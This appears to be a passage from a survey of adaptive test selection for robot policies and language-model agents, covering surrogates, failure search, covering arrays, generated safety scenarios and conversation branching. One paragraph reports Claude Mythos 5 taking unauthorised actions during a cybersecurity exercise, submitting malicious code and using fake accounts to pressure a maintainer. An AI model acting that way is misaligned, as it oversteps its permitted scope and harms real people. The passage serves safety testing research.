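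Random testing was a strong baseline. At a minute per run, adaptive testing saves 20 to 40 minutes per task in reaching the same prediction error. The random baseline also used a Gaussian process surrogate, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing the runs. A tester who has already run a random test can fit a surrogate to its results without more robot time.

Active selection also gave more consistent results from one replay to the next, which helps a tester who can run only one test. But the replays used a single fixed result for each configuration, so they don't show how well the rules work for a policy that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input. The team measured prediction error, not how many failures each method found. They expect larger savings with more factors but tested only three.

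### Allowing for the cost of changes

An active method may ask for a new camera position or a different robot on every run. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, included this cost when choosing which policy to test on which task. Their rule scores each pair by

information gain / (λ · switching cost + 1)

where the information gain is the BALD score and λ sets how much cost matters. For one data set, they set the switching cost at 1 for a new task and 3 for a new robot. With λ = 1, a pair worth 0.30 bits on a new robot scores 0.30/4 = 0.075, while a pair worth 0.10 bits on the current task scores 0.10. The rule stays with the current task.

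The procedure first runs every policy three times on one random task. After that, it runs each chosen policy-task pair three times, picking the pair at random 10% of the time. The surrogate predicts results partly from the wording of the tasks. The team gave verbs extra weight because ordinary language embeddings (numerical representations of text) put tasks with the same object close together even when the actions differed.

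Anwar and colleagues replayed stored results from two sets of published robot tests and from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks. Compared with random selection, choosing runs by information gain estimated the average result of each policy-task pair more accurately for the same testing effort, but it was only marginally better at predicting the full spread of results. On the two sets of published tests, which had four or five policies each, picking a task and running every policy on it generally took less effort than picking pairs one at a time.

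The rule considers only the next run, so it can keep avoiding a laborious change that would make many later runs easier to set up. On a real robot, a tester could instead use the method to choose a batch of runs, then sort them by table height and camera position.

### Retrying failures and filling gaps

Mulligan, the method by Ankile and colleagues, chooses starting states for collecting training data and needs no surrogate model. In most rounds of the marker and nut tasks, up to 25 of the 50 training episodes begin from the exact states where the policy failed in the latest test, with priority given to the runs that went wrong earliest in the task. The remaining episodes use farthest-point selection to fill the largest gaps between the states used so far. An optional setting multiplies each candidate's distance by 1 + βh, where h is the candidate's estimated difficulty from 0 to 1 and β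 sets how much difficulty counts.

Across all rounds of the three real tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 6 to 12 percentage points more often than policies trained from uniformly random states. Part of the gain may come from extra demonstrations that operators recorded after failures. The result supports the rule as a way to choose training data, but it does not show that the rule finds failures faster than other test methods.

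Retrying a failed start shows whether the failure was bad luck. If a policy fails 10% of the time from every starting state, 50 runs produce about five failures, and retrying each of those once produces 0.5 failures on average. If the five failures came from states where the policy always fails, all five retries fail. When estimating a state's failure rate, the tester should leave out the original failure, because that failure is why the state was chosen. Runs from nearby states can then show how far the problem extends.

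The retries have to use the same version of the policy, as Mulligan's do. They also have to run without an operator's help, whereas Mulligan lets an operator step in because it collects the retries for training.

Ankile and colleagues tried eight formulas for difficulty on the cable task, and none predicted failure consistently across rounds. After five rounds, they looked at all the earlier runs and found that success fell from 17.6% when the rope's path was straightest at the first clip to 2.5% when it bent most sharply there. A surrogate fitted to 50 runs could easily have missed this, especially if the bend was not one of its factors.

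### Searching directly for failures

A tester looking for failures can choose the runs that look most likely to fail, but when failures are rare, the early runs may contain none to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often, and using those failures to choose situations for testing the final agent. On humanoid control and simulated driving, their method found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. It depends on the weaker agents failing in similar situations, so it could miss a failure that appears only in the final agent.

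Adaptive stress testing controls what happens during a run as well as how it starts. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the environment's actions at each time step, such as how another aircraft moves. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the program's reward depends on whether a failure occurs and how likely the environment's actions were. A plausible path to failure therefore scores higher than one that requires a series of very unlikely events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports applying the method to a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The method found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

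Other methods generate new tests by altering old ones. STARLA, described in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a varied set of episodes, some faulty and some not, then recombines and mutates them. It keeps those likely to contain faults while preserving variety. MDPFuzz also mutates tests, and it measures which behaviour earlier tests have covered. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) describes a successor, CureFuzz, which replaces the coverage measure with a curiosity score and selects tests for novelty and faults.

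These searches can take many simulator runs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes one remedy, screening candidate tests with surrogate models. One method groups promising tests into clusters and fits a separate surrogate to each cluster, so that no single model has to describe several unrelated problem areas.

In 2026, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, applied failure search to robot policies that pick up one of seven objects in simulation. One of their rules gives each candidate the score

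α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is a random forest's predicted failure probability and d is the distance to the nearest earlier test, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α rises in step with the share of the budget used, up to 0.85. With a quarter of the budget used, a candidate with p = 0.9 and d = 0.1 scores 0.30, while one with p = 0.3 and d = 0.8 scores 0.68. With 80% used, their scores are 0.74 and 0.40, so the rule now prefers the likely failure.

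They compared several such rules with random testing and adaptive random testing, using 200 runs per test and ten repetitions:

| Policy | Failures with random tests | With distance alone | With the best learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing tests by distance alone found hardly more failures than choosing them at random, so nearly all of the gain came from learning where failures occur. The search helped little with OpenVLA, which failed almost everywhere. The first three policies failed in at least a third of random tests, so these results don't show how well the method finds rare failures.

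### Many copies of one failure

A search for failures tends to return to places where it has already found some, because candidates near a known failure are the most likely to fail, and each new failure there strengthens the surrogate's prediction. After 100 runs, the tester may have 60 failures with the same cause.

Kanwal and colleagues saw signs of this when they used a single decision tree as the surrogate, which sometimes concentrated on the dominant failure region. The random forest kept more variety, but only slightly more than random testing. For GR00T-N1.6, the number of failures in 200 runs rose from about 71 with random testing to 131 with the random forest, but the share of movement regions that failing runs passed through rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. Most of the extra failures therefore passed through regions that failures under random testing would also have reached.

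*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-DEG, a search method that varies 25 properties of a simulated scene, including object positions, the camera and the lighting. Q-DEG sorts each scene into one of 10,000 cells according to the policy's internal activations at the start of a run. It then tries to maximise the total of the highest failure rates found in each cell. A second scene in the same cell counts only if its failure rate is higher, so repeating a known failure doesn't raise the total.

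The experiments used 3,200 runs for each of three robot policies, with four runs per scene. For two of the policies, an ordinary optimiser that searched only for failures found about as many usable failure scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the policy for which such scenes were hardest to find, Q-DEG also found more of them than the optimiser did. Sampling uniformly over the full ranges produced 0, 29 and 179 usable scenes for the three policies, because most scenes were so extreme that the policy always failed.

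Q-DEG was designed to produce training data, and two of its choices need changing for tests:

- It gives a score of zero to any scene where all four runs fail, because it needs successful runs to train on. A scene with an 80% failure rate fails all four runs 41% of the time and would then count as harmless. A tester should keep these scenes and check with a demonstration that the task is possible.
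- It records the highest failure rate in each cell, which favours unlucky scenes. If ten scenes in a cell each have a 10% failure rate, there is a 42% chance that at least one fails two or more of its four runs. The tester should repeat the worst scenes before reporting them.

What counts as a copy also depends on how the method measures similarity. Q-DEG compresses the activations to two numbers that keep about half of the variance, so two different problems can land in the same cell. A tester can instead define cells by readable factors, such as object position and lighting, and report how many cells contain a confirmed failure.

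### Why chosen runs can't simply be averaged

The abstract of *FATE-VLA* reports a drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. Only the choice of tests changed, not the policy, and a more thorough search would have produced an even lower rate.

Choosing runs from earlier results can also raise a policy's measured success rate. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran a scripted robot controller 10,000 times on a Latin hypercube sample, and it succeeded 33.3% of the time. Kim then ran it another 10,000 times within the ranges where 30% to 70% of the first runs had succeeded, and it succeeded 63.9% of the time. The paper also gives a combined rate of 48.6%, which mostly reflects the two samples being the same size. If the second sample had been 1,000 runs instead of 10,000, the combined rate would have been about 36%.

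Importance weighting corrects for the choice of runs if the tester knows how likely each input was to be chosen. Let w(x) be the input's share of actual use, q(x) the probability that the test picks it, and z equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ z_i · w(x_i) / q(x_i)

An input that the test picks ten times as often as it occurs in use counts one tenth as much. This weighting cancels the extra sampling on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the test has some chance of picking every input on which the policy can fail.

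Suppose hard inputs make up 10% of use and fail 50% of the time, while easy inputs fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%. A tester picks hard inputs with a probability of 80% and gets these results from 100 runs:

| | Hard inputs | Easy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual use | 10% | 90% |
| Runs | 80 | 20 |
| Failures | 40 | 1 |
| Weight of each run | 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 | 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 |
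| Weighted failures | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The raw failure rate is 41%. The weighted rate is (5.0 + 4.5)/100 = 9.5%, which is correct, but a single easy failure accounts for nearly half of it. The estimate would have been 5% with no easy failures and 14% with two. The standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for 100 ordinary random runs, so here the focused test gives a worse estimate of the average.

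Weighting helps much more when failures are rare and the search concentrates on the inputs where they occur. In the earlier example, a policy fails half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If half of 100 runs go to that 1%, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.09 percentage points. Random sampling would need roughly 6,600 runs to match that. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of weighting to get unbiased failure rates from deliberately difficult tests.

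Most of the selection rules above always run the candidate with the highest score. Every other candidate then has zero probability of being run, and no weighting can correct for that. The tester can instead draw each run at random, giving higher-scoring candidates higher probabilities, and record those probabilities. If at least 10% of the draws come from the operational distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

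Another option is to average the surrogate's predictions over the operational distribution, but any error in the surrogate carries over into the estimate. The simplest solution is to reserve part of the budget for ordinary random runs, estimate the failure rate from those runs alone, and use the search to locate failures.

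## Choosing scenarios for language-model agents

The test input for an agent is a scenario, which consists of the customer's messages, the records the agent can reach, the behaviour of its tools and a rule for deciding whether the run succeeded. Scenarios are harder to choose than positions for a nut on a table. Text has no natural coordinates, so a tester can't halve the distance between two complaints or see where the gaps in coverage are. A run may take dozens of tool calls, and the same scenario can pass once and fail the next time. Someone also has to work out the correct outcome for each scenario, while a robot's success check often stays the same from run to run.

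A factor table can make up for the missing coordinates if it includes the right factors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and what evidence supports it. Its list of situations to test could fill several rows of a factor table, and includes tool and network failures, conflicting instructions, hostile instructions hidden in outside documents, out-of-date data and slow handovers to a human. It also proposes a coverage record that flags untested conditions.

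### From a configuration to a scenario

Row 2 of the refund agent's pairwise array combines a damaged item, the last day for refunds, a missing purchase date, a tool that times out once, a pushy customer and Spanish. To run this test, the tester has to write the customer's messages (or have a second language model play the customer), create an order without a purchase date, make the lookup tool time out on its first call, and decide what the agent should do.

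The last step is awkward if the order has no purchase date, because the agent can't tell that this is the last day. If the tester puts the date in a payment record that the agent can look up, the correct outcome is a refund. Without that record, the agent should perhaps ask for a receipt. The factor table doesn't specify which case applies, and a tester who overlooks this may mark a sensible agent as failing.

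### What the runs cost

The cost of testing depends on the number of runs, the price of each and the time it takes to judge them. For judging, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, allow a person about five minutes per output, in their case a summary of a few pages of code. With five runs per configuration, the refund agent's tests would cost:

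| Test set | Configurations | Runs | At $0.10 a run | At $1 a run | At $10 a run | Human judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 12 | 60 | $6 | $60 | $600 | 5 hours |
| Every triple | at least 36 | at least 180 | $18 | $180 | $1,800 | 15 hours |
| Everything | 648 | 3,240 | $324 | $3,240 | $32,400 | 270 hours |

The three prices are assumptions, because the cost of a run depends on the model and the length of the task. A tester can replace them with the average bill from a few trial runs.

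At a dollar a run, moving from pairs to triples adds only $120 in model fees, but it also requires writing at least 24 more scenarios and judging 120 more runs. Testing all 648 configurations makes sense only if software can set up and judge the scenarios. A seventh factor with three levels would raise the full set to 9,720 runs, while the minimum for pairs and triples would stay at 60 and 180 runs. Hsu and colleagues also treat a change of model or tools as a possible reason to test again, so these expenses can recur.

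Ackerman and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale with a code-summary system that had roughly 200,000 combinations of prompt style, input, model settings and processing steps. A pairwise set, which includes every pair of option values at least once, needed only 12 combinations. They suggest judging about 30 code samples per combination, which would take 30 hours for the 12 combinations and 500,000 hours for all of them.

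They then propose a statistical model to find which factors matter most. A small array limits what such a model can show. For the refund agent, a model with a baseline and a separate effect for each level has 13 unknowns, but the pairwise array has only 12 rows. Even with unlimited repeats, these rows can't separate all the single-factor effects, let alone the effects of pairs. The array can find failures, but explaining them requires testing more combinations.

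### Covering arrays for wording and order

Researchers have also used covering arrays to vary the wording of questions. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel and Leithner treated words in a question as factors and their synonyms as levels. They generated pairwise sets of reworded questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, and ran them on two language models, T5 and LLaMA.

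If four words in the complaint "My parcel arrived broken and I want a refund" have three options each, there are 81 versions, and nine of them are enough to include every pair of options from different words. The tester doesn't need to work out new answers, because a synonym should leave the correct answer unchanged.

That assumption gets weaker as more words are replaced. Changing "refund" to "credit" changes the request, and "faulty" doesn't mean that the parcel broke on the way. If each replacement has a 2% chance of changing the correct answer, a sentence with ten replacements has an 18% chance of carrying the wrong label. The method therefore makes it easy to generate many runs, but hard to keep their labels correct. Like the reworded robot instructions in *LIBERO-Plus*, it also can't detect an agent that ignores the wording altogether.

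A tester can also systematically vary the order of items in a text. A sequence covering array is a list of orderings in which any t items appear in every possible order somewhere in the list, though not necessarily next to each other. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) uses one with t = 3 to reorder the answers to multiple-choice questions. Its six orderings are ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB.

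With D left out, these six orderings become ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all the possible orders of A, B and C. The same holds for any other three options. There are 24 ordered triples and each ordering contains four, so no shorter list could include them all. Testing every ordering of the four options would take 24 runs instead of six.

The team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than today's agents use, questions from eight subjects in their original order and in these six. Five of the subjects show the range of results:

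| Subject | Correct in the original order | Answer changed in at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% |
| Business ethics | 63% | 63% |
| College computer science | 54% | 79% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% |

On four subjects, they also ran all 23 other orderings. With the six orderings, they had found between 78% and 100% of the questions whose answer changed under at least one ordering in the full set. That is a good result for about a quarter of the runs, but six orderings picked at random might have done as well, and the team didn't test that.

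Order also doesn't explain every change. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same ordering. In algebra, its accuracy was about chance, and a model that guesses would almost never choose the same answer seven times. Repeating the original order would show how many changes come from chance.

The six orderings also never put option A or D third, or option C second, even with the original ABCD included. If a model tends to avoid the third answer, these tests would miss the resulting errors on questions where the correct answer is A or D. Four orderings, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, would place every option in every position.

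For an agent, the items could be search results, tools in a menu or requests within one message. Ten search results have 3.6 million orderings, but by the random-filling argument used for ordinary covering arrays, a set of 37 can include every relative order of any three results. The tester must check that reordering doesn't change the correct action, as it would if the customer asked for "the first one".

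### Choosing messages by text distance

A shop with thousands of logged messages doesn't need to invent wording for its tests, but it can't test every message. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) modifies adaptive random testing for this problem. Its method draws candidates from an existing pool of inputs instead of generating them.

The method needs a distance between texts. The best on average was normalized compression distance, which relies on the fact that similar texts compress well together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x and C(xy) that of x and y joined, the distance is

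[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two messages compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. Two identical messages would have a distance close to 0. Another option is to compare the messages' embeddings, which are close together when the messages have similar meanings, even if they share few words.

Yoon and colleagues tried the method on 46 prompt templates with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They scored each test order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, so a random order scores about 50. Compression distance improved the score by 7.24% on average, or roughly 3.6 points, but the results differed greatly between tasks:

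| Task | Random order | Compression distance | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions to a position | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Completing balanced brackets | 49.8 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Sorting descriptions into categories | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 52.2 | 45.9 | 59.7 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the best distance depends on the task and leave predicting it to future work. Until someone can predict it, a tester who picks one distance may find failures later than one who tests in random order.

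A variant of the method measured distance only from inputs that had passed, so that the search could stay near known failures. This helped on 32 of the 46 tasks, but by less than 1% on average. Choosing 500 of 1,000 inputs took 67 seconds, so computing time is not an obstacle.

The method needs no factor table, and logged messages have realistic wording. Its weakness for agents is that text distance compares only the messages, which are just part of the scenario. Two customers might send the same sentence when one has a complete record and the other has two conflicting entries. The distance between their messages is zero, but the agent's tasks are quite different. A sensible approach would be to use a covering array to choose the configurations and text distance to choose several varied messages for each. The experiments used prompts with a single known answer, so the gain for agents is unknown.

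### Scenarios written by a model

Another option is to have a language model write whole scenarios within strata that the tester has fixed. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, did this for agent safety, with 16 kinds of risk as strata. They built each stratum as follows:

1. Write a specification of the failure, the limits of the agent's authority, the safe and risky courses of action, and the criteria for judging a run.
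2. Have human experts write seven complete scenarios.
3. Have GPT-5.4 write 100 more from the specification and the seven examples.
4. Have a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, score them. Remove those with serious faults and keep 60, limiting the number with similar subjects or tools.

This gives 67 scenarios per stratum and 1,072 in total. In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the source records show that it still needs a fire-safety reinspection. A model playing the user presses the agent to close the file, and the agent fails if it closes it.

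The team ran 12 agents on every scenario under two sets of instructions, one stressing trust in the agent and the other warning it about limits. The judge found 47.1% of the 25,728 runs unsafe. The rate was highest, at 77.9%, for misleading information like the permit summary. The overall rate is not an estimate of how often these agents act unsafely in ordinary use, because every stratum has the same number of scenarios and the simulated user applies pressure.

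Preparation work grows in proportion to the number of strata, since each one needs a specification and seven human examples. Within a stratum, the tester doesn't control which subjects, tools and kinds of pressure the model combines, so sixty varied scenarios may leave out many pairs of factor levels. A tester can label each scenario with its factor levels and measure the t-way coverage, or give the model one row of a covering array at a time and ask for a scenario that fits it.

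GPT-5.4 also built the simulated tools, simulated the user and served as the main judge. If it misjudges a kind of risk, the same mistake may affect both the scenarios and the verdicts. Jia and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three other models, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of runs. This comparison checks the verdicts but can't reveal situations that GPT-5.4 left out of the scenarios.

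### What existing safety tests leave out

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how many unsafe situations a safety benchmark misses. Nobody has a complete list of such situations, so they measured coverage indirectly, counting a new scenario as covered if lessons from the benchmark were enough to prevent failure in it.

The audit first turns each benchmark case into a short rule, such as a requirement to confirm a recipient. It then selects a small set of rules, between 7 and 20 per environment, that makes the agent safe on the benchmark cases. Next, a model writes 500 new scenarios. The audit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one after another, each time retesting only the scenarios that are still unsafe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 still unsafe at the end.

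To write the new scenarios, the model lists 25 chains of tool calls, each with a step that could go wrong, then turns each chain into 20 concrete cases. For example, a user asks an agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the file to whichever comes first. In 11 of 12 environments, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this method had a higher uncovered rate than two simpler ways of generating scenarios.

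Across the 12 environments and the three agents in the main experiment, uncovered rates ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. The rates for four environments of one benchmark, with GPT-5 added from a later test, show how much the result depends on the agent:

| Environment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 56.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| Health | 69.6% | 62.0% | 18.2% | 13.4% |
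| Travel | 51.8% | 63.2% | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Social media | 63.4% | 58.8% | 11.0% | 7.6% |

Every column uses the same benchmark, so the benchmark alone can't determine the uncovered rate. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to apply a rule to cases the rule doesn't mention. A weak agent may also score well because it fails to complete the task. For example, an agent that never manages to send the file can't send it to the wrong person.

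Random behaviour also pushes the rate down. The email environment has 12 rules, so a scenario counts as uncovered only if it fails all 12 retests. If each retest is a single run, a scenario that fails 80% of the time regardless of the rules has only a 7% chance of being counted. The audit therefore mostly counts failures that happen almost every time. Repeating each retest and removing a scenario only when its failure rate drops below a set limit would correct this.

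In two environments, the team also calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 scenarios. The rate rose at first and then flattened within that range, at a different level in each environment. The team took this to suggest that further scenarios bring diminishing gains.

The search may still be finding new problems after the rate flattens, because the rate is the share of scenarios tried that uncover a failure. At a steady 50%, the last ten scenarios uncover five failures, as many as any other ten. A better curve would count distinct kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues already classify failures by how the error enters, where in the process it occurs and what separates the right action from the wrong one. If new scenarios stopped adding new combinations of these three, the tester would have some reason to stop.

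### How generated scenarios go wrong

Near-duplicates make a test set look larger than it is. Suppose 60 scenarios are 20 situations in three versions each, and the three versions always give the same result. For an agent that fails half the time, the standard error of the failure rate is then about 11 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for 60 separate situations. Text distance can help find near-duplicates, but it misses scenarios that test the same decision with different names and settings. Comparing the scenarios' factor levels and correct actions catches more of them.

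Some generated tasks are impossible. For example, a model may write a request to email Alice but leave her out of the contact list. For ordinary tasks, Chen and colleagues require every person to have a unique name, lists to hold three to five entries, and the data to make the task possible. They also discard files that don't follow the required format, though a correctly formatted file can still describe an impossible task.

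Unrealistic wording can change how the agent behaves. Generated users tend to state their requests completely and make the trap obvious, while real customers leave things out. An agent may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test. The tester can mix generated messages with real ones from the logs and ask support staff to pick out the generated ones. If they nearly always can, the generated wording needs to be more realistic.

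Wrong labels distort the results most when failures are rare. If an agent fails 5% of the time and the judge mislabels 10% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones, the measured failure rate is 14%, and most of the reported failures are the judge's mistakes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 128 of 160 runs, and the judge contradicted them on 19 of those 128.

Jia and colleagues also had two people review 160 of the generated scenarios, ten per stratum, for correct risk labels, realism and suitable tools. Of the 320 ratings, 307 were passes, and the reviewers agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios. The other 13 scenarios account for all 13 failing ratings, so every time one reviewer failed a scenario, the other passed it. Two people who each failed 4% of scenarios at random would agree about as often, so the review gives little evidence that either person could recognise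 a bad scenario.

A more informative check would work like this:

1. Draw the sample at random within each stratum. Jia and colleagues took scenarios in the order their filter had kept them, which could favour the better ones.
2. Add some scenarios with deliberate faults, such as a missing record or a wrong label, without telling the reviewers which they are.
3. Have each reviewer write down the correct outcome before seeing the generated label, and complete the task with the agent's tools.
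4. Count how many planted faults the reviewers find. If they miss half, the real fault rate is probably about twice what they report.

The sample also has to be large enough. If ten scenarios sampled from one stratum show no faults, up to 26% of that stratum could still be faulty at 95% confidence, by the exact version of the 3/n rule. With 60 fault-free scenarios, the limit is about 5%.

### Replaying a scenario with one factor changed

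When a scenario produces a worrying failure, the tester can replay the scenario with one factor changed to see whether that factor affects the result. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

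In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model through simulated replications of the exercise and also asked it about the exercise's scope. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore need to run a scenario rather than only ask the agent about it.

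Measuring the effect of changing a factor takes many runs. Nine failures in 43 is a rate of 21%. A tester needs about 185 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves this rate.

Using many scenarios instead of one shows whether a factor matters more widely. Jia and colleagues replayed 180 of their scenarios with a limit of ten conversational turns instead of four, keeping the agent and its instructions the same. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

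| Kind of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe with four turns | Unsafe with ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability over long tasks | 35 | 22 | 28 |
| Drifting from the original goal | 35 | 22 | 22 |
| The other 14 kinds | 110 | 34 | 39 |
| Total | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) |

The total rose by 11, but, as with the robot policies under combined changes, the net figure could combine changes in both directions. Eleven scenarios becoming unsafe and none becoming safe would be strong evidence of an effect, while 30 becoming unsafe and 19 becoming safe could easily be luck. Running the four-turn version again would show how many results change by chance. The longer limit also gives the simulated user more attempts to persuade the agent, so even a clear increase wouldn't prove that the agent becomes less reliable as a conversation grows.

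## Covering what happens during an agent's run

Even a well-chosen starting scenario can lead to many different runs. If a customer could plausibly respond in three ways at each of five turns, one refund request could lead to 3^5 = 243 conversations, before counting differences in tool results and the agent's decisions. Repeating the scenario mostly produces the common conversations. A reply that the simulated customer gives in 2% of runs has an 82% chance of never appearing in ten runs, so a failure that depends on it will probably be missed.

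### Branching from saved conversations

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, present DIVERT, a method that returns to a point in a finished conversation and has the customer say something different:

1. Run each task from the start one or more times. Before every customer turn, save the conversation, the agent's state, the tool databases and the simulator's state.
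2. Take one of the finished runs. A language model picks the customer turn where a different reply would change the agent's behaviour most.
3. The model writes three alternative replies that keep the customer's goal. Choose the one least similar in meaning to the original, as measured by embeddings.
4. Restore the state saved just before that turn, insert the new reply and let the conversation continue.
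5. Add the new run to the collection and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

In one airline conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a booking but had no proof of insurance, so the agent escalated the case and left the booking in place. DIVERT went back in the conversation and had the customer give an insurance confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the booking, although the airline's record showed no insurance.

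Nakash and colleagues use two measures. Efficiency is the number of failed runs per 100,000 tokens that the agent generates. Coverage is the number of distinct tasks with at least one failure. On 50 airline tasks, with the model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, they found:

| Runs per task | Agent tokens | Failed runs per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 full run | 203,000 | 15.7 | 32 |
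| 2 full runs | 388,000 | 15.0 | 37 |
| 4 full runs | 715,000 | 16.4 | 40 |
| 6 full runs | 1.1 million | 15.2 | 40 |
| 8 full runs | 1.5 million | 14.7 | 41 |
| 2 full runs, 4 branches | 1.0 million | 18.2 | 43 |
| 2 full runs, 8 branches | 1.4 million | 19.7 | 44 |

Eight full runs used twice as many tokens as four and found failures in one more task. Some levelling off was inevitable, because only ten tasks without a known failure remained after four runs. But two full runs and four branches found failures in three more tasks than six full runs did, using slightly fewer tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, branching found failures in 38 tasks and the six full runs in 33. With Llama 4 Maverick, branching found failures in 40 tasks and the six full runs in 42, but branching used half the tokens.

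The different replies matter more than the branching. Averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks, 12 full runs per task found failures in 78 tasks. Eight full runs and four branches found failures in 75 tasks when the customer carried on from the chosen point, and in 81 with the full method. DIVERT's instructions also call for a reply that challenges the agent. Full runs with an equally challenging customer might do as well, but the experiments don't include them.

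The number of failed runs per token can also overstate what a tester has learned. A branch inherits everything before the branching point, so one early mistake can make the original run and all its branches fail. Counting distinct failed tasks avoids this, but a task with two unrelated problems then counts only once. Since this agent failed 32 of the 50 tasks on the first attempt, the results provide little evidence about finding rare failures in a good agent.

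### Guiding tests by the behaviour of several agents

When several agents work together, the order in which they act can vary too. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, apply fuzzing to such systems, which means running software on many automatically altered inputs. Their tool, FLARE, first has a language model read the application's code and prompts. The model writes a specification of what each agent should do, which tools it may call, who depends on whom and when the work should end. It also lists the behaviours that could occur, which provide the denominators for two coverage measures:

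- **Intra-agent coverage** is the share of listed behaviours of individual agents that the tests have produced. The list includes some faulty behaviours, such as three empty messages in a row.
- **Inter-agent coverage** is the share of permitted orders of action that the tests have produced.

One application makes short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. If the agents can speak freely, two orders are permitted, because either the voice or the graphics can come first. If the workflow is fixed, there is only one. With so few orders, a single run can take inter-agent coverage from 0% to 100%.

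FLARE keeps each task's wording but changes an agent's model or its temperature, which controls randomness. Where the agents can speak freely, it may also change their starting order. When a run raises either coverage measure, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that task and that kind of change. Afterwards, one language model compares the logs with the specification, and another checks the findings.

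On 16 small open-source applications, FLARE found 56 failures in the agents' behaviour and 5 crashes. Of the 56, 25 were failures to carry out a task properly, 16 were tool problems, 11 were failures to stop at the right time and 4 were cases of agents acting out of order. In the video application, a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so after making the video the director couldn't end the work, and the system looped.

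The three comparison tools found 6, 4 and 2 crashes but none of the other failures, because they could detect only crashes. The gap between them and FLARE therefore doesn't show that coverage guidance helped, and one of them found slightly more crashes than FLARE did. A fairer test would apply FLARE's log checks to the runs the other tools produced. FLARE's inter-agent coverage was 96.9%, against 87.4% for the comparison tools, but intra-agent coverage hardly differed, at about 91% against 90%.

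### Tools, paths and models

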